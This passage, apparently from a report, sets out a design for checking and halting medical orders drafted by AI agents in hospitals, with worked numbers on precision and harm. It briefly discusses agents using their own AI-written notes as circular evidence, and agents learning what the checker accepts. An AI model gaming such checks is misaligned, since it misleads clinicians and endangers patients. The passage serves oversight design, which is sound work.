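This position has the best support, because a gap in the record means something different for a clinician than for an agent. The clinician may have seen an infected cut on the patient's hand that the record doesn't mention, while the agent has only the record and perhaps the conversation. An agent could reason better than the clinician and still lack the fact that decides the case. A refusal also disrupts an agent much less than a clinician.

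One objection is that clinicians will approve whatever the agent couldn't justify. If they can approve a halted draft with one click, the halt is just a soft stop. The design below asks the clinician for a reason, but in the Philadelphia group's painkiller trial, requiring a response made no detectable difference. Much of the benefit would therefore have to come from orders that the agent corrects or withdraws before a clinician sees them. The simulations cover the agent's part and the hospital studies cover the clinician's, but nobody has tested the two together.

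### The design, step by step

1. The agent drafts the order, states the indication and cites the entries in the record that support it. It can write drafts but can't commit them.
2. A program takes a snapshot of the record, so that the evidence can't change during the check.
3. Fixed rules check the patient, the dates, the relevant results and any duplicate orders. They also fetch the payer's answer on coverage.
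4. A language model reads the notes and reports whether they support the order, contradict it or are silent. It must quote the passage it relies on, and a program confirms that the passage exists.
5. If the order passes, the program sends it to a clinician to sign, or commits it if the hospital has given the agent that authority.
6. If the order fails, the program returns it to the agent with all the faults listed. The agent can search again, change the order or withdraw it, and has two attempts.
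7. If the order still fails, it goes to a named clinician with the missing or conflicting evidence.

In the amoxicillin example, the agent would cite a remark in the conversation as evidence of sinusitis. The model would report that the remark was about last winter and that today's note mentions no infection. The agent would search the record again, find no supporting evidence and withdraw the order. If the clinician had meant to treat the cut, they could still order the drug themselves.

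The rules in step 3 can be ordinary. In the Charité simulation, Eminovic and colleagues ran eight basic checks at every level of protection. The software confirmed, for example, that everything in one action concerned the same patient, that a repeated request didn't create a second entry, and that the agent wasn't working from an outdated version.

Duplicates can also arise when the connection fails just after the agent sends an order, because the agent can't tell whether the record saved it. In the method from *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) (its MedGuard is not the Taiwanese system of the same name), the software searches for matching orders before it writes one, and searches again if the record's reply is unclear. If exactly one new match has appeared, the software treats the order as saved. If none has, it tries once more, and in any other case it treats the outcome as unresolved.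 The method assumes that nobody else is writing to the record at that moment, which a hospital ward can't guarantee.

The model in step 4 should extract facts and leave the decision to fixed rules wherever the hospital can write them. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with small language models. In its system, MedDEx, the model reads the patient's record and fills in a set of facts, a program follows the clinical guideline to a decision, and the model writes up the result. On one benchmark, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the same model.

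The program still depends on the facts the model gives it, and its fixed rules can't correct a tumor size that the model misread. On 1,000 lung cancer cases, the same version of MedDEx got the exact stage right only about 30% of the time, even though a program calculated the stage. This was still better than any other method the researchers tried with that model.

### Silence, contradiction and coverage

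The system should ask a question when the record lacks the information needed to check an order. More caution is needed when the record contradicts the order, although the record can also be wrong, as with the laxatives that patients had refused. The table shows how the design would treat each result.

| Result | What happens to the agent's draft | What the clinician sees if the agent can't resolve it |
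|---|---|---|
| Supported | It goes forward | The order, with its indication and evidence |
| Silent | The agent searches for evidence or withdraws the order | What the software searched and what is missing, with a box for the reason |
| Contradicted | The agent changes or withdraws the order | The conflicting entry, with its author and time |
| Supported only by AI-written text | It waits | The statement that needs confirmation |
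| Not covered | It waits, if the order is routine and the agent would have committed it alone | The payer's reason |
| Check failed to run | It waits | A notice that the check failed, separate from any clinical concern |

The message to the clinician should be specific. A clinician who sees only "Indication missing" may pick any diagnosis from a list. A better message is "No infection found in today's note, results or problem list. What is the amoxicillin for?" This tells the clinician what the check didn't find and lets them answer honestly, including with a suspected condition. If an entry in the record contradicts the order, the clinician or a nurse should be able to dispute that entry and run the check again.

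The agent must not be able to supply missing evidence by adding a diagnosis to the problem list or rewriting the note. It can cite an existing entry that it missed the first time, such as a throat swab result. If the agent changes only the stated reason, and not the order or the evidence, the software should send the draft to the clinician. The software should keep its result until something relevant changes.

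### When the AI's note supports the AI's order

An AI-written note can make the same AI's mistaken order look justified, such as when the software mishears the remark about last winter and records twelve days of sinusitis. A second model that reads only the note can't detect this circular evidence, however capable it is.

The record can also stop showing that the evidence came from the AI. Suppose the clinician signs the note without noticing the error, and the software copies the diagnosis to the problem list. Next month, another agent finds sinusitis on the list and treats it as an older, independent entry, so the diagnosis now seems to have two sources even though nobody made it.

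The remedy is to record each statement's source and keep that information with the statement when someone copies it. The Charité simulation labeled every document with its author's role, creation time, level of trust and release status. Alerts from automated image analysis had their own status, which kept them separate from final reports. A hospital would need similar labels for individual statements, because a single note can mix a doctor's observations with AI-written text.

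The check could then give evidence different weight according to its origin:

- Laboratory results, vital signs and earlier diagnoses that a clinician made independently can support an order.
- An AI-written statement can support an order after a clinician has confirmed that particular statement. A signature at the bottom of the note isn't enough, since clinicians may sign without reading every line.
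- An AI-written statement that nobody has confirmed can't support an order from the same AI, or from another AI that relied on the same transcript.

A snapshot of the record stops an agent from adding evidence after the check has begun, but not from relying on a false note it wrote earlier. If the visit was recorded, the check could compare the note with the recording, which would catch a misheard word but not a mistaken diagnosis.

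Confirming statements takes time, so the software should ask only about those that an order depends on. For the amoxicillin, it could ask the clinician one question, "Sinusitis for twelve days: did you diagnose this today?" The clinician might still click yes without thinking, but answering is much easier than reviewing the whole note.

### ClinGuard's four verdicts

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a similar separation between an agent and a checker. Their worked example is finding a place in a nursing facility for a patient who is leaving the hospital. The agent drafts the referral, and a separate program checks it against a fixed snapshot of the record and returns one of four verdicts:

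- **Approve:** the action can go ahead.
- **Revise:** the agent must supply something that is missing.
- **Veto:** the rules prohibit the action.
- **Escalate:** a person must decide.

The program applies five gates in order and stops at the first failure. The gates cover permissions and privacy, the source of every claim, the hospital's policies, completeness and consistency, and the person responsible for the action. Stopping at the first failure is simple, but an agent told of only one fault may fix it and leave a worse one, as happened at the Charité with the embolism labeled "definitely absent". Listing all the faults at once would reduce that risk.

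In the design above, if the record neither supported nor contradicted an order, the order would first get a "revise" verdict, and then "escalate" if the agent found nothing. An order that the record contradicted would get a veto and go to a person, who might find that the record was wrong.

ClinGuard also has a useful way of handling missing data. One rule treats a patient's circulation as unstable if their average blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if they are receiving a drug to raise it, or if their blood lactate is at least 4 millimoles per liter. If the record contains neither blood pressure readings nor data on those drugs, the program returns "unknown" and sends the case to the attending physician. A model can fill some gaps by reading the notes, but the program treats any answer with confidence below a set threshold, initially 0.9, as unknown.

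Wu and colleagues have tested the system only on stored and synthetic records. In one test of 674 referrals, it sent 656 back to the agent, and revision fixed at least one fault in 94.4% of those. All 674 still ended in an escalation or a veto, partly because the records lacked documents the rules required, including a screening form, insurance details and contact records. Only about a fifth of the escalations involved a hard block, but in a real hospital, staff would have had to deal with every case. Hospitals should find out how often their records contain a piece of evidence before requiring it.

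The researchers also planted faults in proposals, such as an invented policy number or an outdated snapshot. The system caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records from real patients, but the researchers chose the faults to match the system's checks, and none of the faults was an unjustified drug or test. They plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals. Three of the five authors have applied for a patent on the methods.

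### Urgent orders, time limits and failures

In an emergency, the clinician should order directly, and the halt shouldn't apply. An agent may prepare the order to save time but should not commit it alone. If an urgent draft fails the check, the software should show it to the clinician at once while the agent looks for evidence in the background. Someone can review the missing documentation the next day.

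Every halted draft also needs a deadline and a person responsible for it, since the Philadelphia orders probably stalled because a distracted clinician never made the call. In ClinGuard's example, a nursing facility has four hours to acknowledge a referral before the case goes to a case manager. A drug order would need much shorter limits. As a starting point, the hospital might allow five minutes for an urgent draft and until the end of the visit for a routine one, then alert the next named person. If the deadline passes, the software should neither commit the order nor silently delete it.

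The checks can be quick. In ClinGuard's tests, they took a median of about a tenth of a second, while the whole process took 24 to 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the agent's model. A clinician at the screen would notice a delay that long, so the software should check drafts during the visit and repeat only the quick rules at signing, unless the order or the notes have changed.

If ClinGuard can't reach its checker, confirm which policy applies or write to its log, it authorizes nothing. HL7's coverage guide instead lets the clinician continue when a payer's server is slow. Each choice makes sense for the party it affects, so if the clinical check stops working, the agent's drafts should wait and clinicians should be able to order as usual. The hospital then needs enough staff to manage without the agent during an outage, which could be difficult if clinicians have come to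 depend on it.

The clinician responsible for the patient should be able to release most halted drafts on their own by giving a reason. Requiring a second person would recreate the delays the design is meant to avoid. For a short list of very dangerous orders, such as isotretinoin during pregnancy, the hospital could require a pharmacist's agreement, whoever drafted the order. A release desk must be open whenever its block is active. UMass Memorial met this condition by switching off its *C. difficile* block at night and on weekends. No AI agent should be able to release its own draft or another agent's.

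The hospital also has to decide which orders an agent may commit without a signature. Liu and Liu suggest writing an "automation scope of practice", which lists the agent's permissions and the conditions for using them. A separate safety case sets out the local evidence for granting those permissions and the risks that remain. For example, a hospital might start by letting the agent order potassium replacement within set limits but only draft antibiotic orders. ClinGuard is stricter and lets an agent act independently only on low-risk administrative tasks.

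The log should contain the snapshot, each version of the order, the evidence, the verdicts, the checker's version, and the name of anyone who released the draft, with their reason. ClinGuard makes its log hard to alter by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone with enough access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole log, so the system also has to publish a fingerprint periodically somewhere the hospital team doesn't control.

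### How often a halt would be right

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent drafts 1,000 orders and 30 of them (3%) have no good reason. A check that detects 90% of these catches 27. If it also wrongly flags 7% of the other 970, it produces about 68 false halts. Block precision, the share of halts that are correct, is then 27 out of 95, or 28%.

If the agent clears 80% of the false halts by finding evidence it had failed to cite, about 14 false halts remain and precision rises to 67%. This improvement only requires giving the agent a chance to reply before anyone interrupts the clinician, and the checker can stay the same.

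Whether a halt is better than a warning also depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be block precision and $r$ the share of warnings that clinicians heed when the order is unsupported. $H$ is the average harm from an unsupported order that goes ahead, and $D$ is the average harm from a false halt. A warning lets through a share $1-r$ of the unsupported orders it flags, so its expected harm per flagged order is $p(1-r)H$. A halt stops all of them but delays the justified orders, so its expected harm is $(1-p)D$. Ignoring clinicians' time, halting is better when

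$$p(1-r)H > (1-p)D, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{D} > \frac{1-p}{p(1-r)}.$$

The table gives the result for four situations. The last two columns show how harmful an unsupported order must be, compared with a false halt, before halting is the better choice.

| Unsupported orders | False halts the agent clears | Precision | Clinicians heed 40% of warnings | Nobody reads the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
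| 3% | None | 28% | 4.2D | 2.5D |
| 3% | 80% | 67% | 0.84D | 0.50D |
| 1% | None | 11% | 12.8D | 7.7D |
| 1% | 80% | 39% | 2.6D | 1.5D |

For a routine course of amoxicillin, an hour's delay usually does little harm, while a needless week of antibiotics can cause diarrhea or an allergic reaction. Halting the order could easily be worthwhile even if the agent doesn't revise it. For the first dose of an antibiotic in sepsis, a delay could be fatal, so the same check should only warn the clinician. A hospital therefore needs to set the check differently for different orders.

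For a cheap blood test, both harms are small and the clinician's time may matter most. If each halt takes 30 seconds to resolve, the clinician would spend about 47 minutes per 1,000 orders on the 95 halts that occur without revision, or about 20 minutes on the 41 that remain after revision.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **A halt stops every unsupported order it catches.** If clinicians released one in five of them anyway, the thresholds in the 3% example would rise from 4.2D to 6.3D without revision, and from 0.84D to 1.3D with it.
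- **Warnings never lead clinicians to drop a justified order.** If they sometimes do, warning is more harmful than the formula implies.
- **Clinicians keep heeding 40% of warnings.** If the share fell to 15%, as with duplicate tests in Cleveland's regional hospitals, the thresholds would be 3.0D and 0.59D.
- **The agent's revisions clear only justified orders.** If five of the 27 unsupported orders also got through, precision would fall to about 62%, and patients would be exposed to those five orders.

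The 7% is close to the rate at which the model judges in Ghafouri's study flagged correct runs after seeing the record's responses. The Charité system did much worse, with about three unnecessary blocks for every four tasks. No study has measured the 80%, and it may be optimistic. An agent can clear a false halt by finding evidence it overlooked, but not if the only evidence is something the clinician knows but hasn't recorded. In a hospital with poor notes, revision might clear very few false halts.

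Precision can also fall when the agent responds well to a refusal. If it withdraws 20 of the 27 unsupported orders after the first refusal, clinicians see only the other seven and 14 false halts. Precision among the halts clinicians see is then 34%, although the check has prevented just as many bad orders. Holding the remaining drafts is justified only if an unsupported order is at least about 3.2 times as harmful as a false halt, so a warning might be enough at that stage if a clinician is there to read it.

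### Testing and monitoring

Before the check can halt anything, the hospital should test it silently, as the Boston hospital does with new alerts. Wu and colleagues suggest at least a few hundred cases for each task and hospital unit, but acknowledge that this minimum has not been validated. The clinicians who judge the results should not have written the rules, and they should look most closely at borderline cases. Each rule also has to pass tests on three kinds of case: those it must catch, those it must let through, and those where it must return "unknown". A hospital could easily forget the last kind, which tests how the rule handles a record that lacks the information it needs.

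The hospital should also write down in advance what it expects, so that it is harder to call any change a success afterwards. For example, Lambert (2022) predicted that the indication alerts would raise the rate of mistakes that clinicians caught themselves from 158 to 196 per 100,000 orders.

After launch, the hospital should track the following for each type of order:

| Measure | Why it matters |
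|---|---|
| Block precision, at the first refusal and at the clinician's screen | Shows whether the agent is resolving false halts and what clinicians still have to deal with |
| Time from halt to decision, with urgent orders counted separately | An average can hide a few dangerous delays |
| What happened to patients whose orders were never released | Some of the orders will have been justified |
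| Unsupported orders in a random sample of those that passed | The log of halts doesn't contain the check's misses |
| Accuracy of diagnoses that clinicians add at a halt | A drop suggests that they are entering whatever releases the order |
| Revisions in which the agent changed only the stated reason | The agent may be learning what the check accepts |
| Halted orders that clinicians then placed themselves | Many of these may point to a poor rule or to careless approval |

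Wu and colleagues also monitor the mix of verdicts with a measure called entropy:

$$E = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of cases that receive verdict $v$. Entropy rises as the verdicts become more varied. It is zero when every case gets the same verdict, whether that is approval or escalation, so the hospital also needs to see the share of each verdict. A sudden change in entropy from its usual level triggers a review, and so does an approval rate of 100% when the policies haven't changed recently.

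Reviewers should look for harmful delays every month, as the investigators did in Philadelphia, and agree beforehand on what would make them suspend the halts. They will need many cases, because even if they find no harmful delay in 150 false halts, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. That may be too high for urgent drugs, so the hospital should keep the check in silent mode or use warnings for them until it has better evidence. It should also return to silent testing whenever it changes the agent, the checker or the rules, because the earlier error rates may no longer apply.
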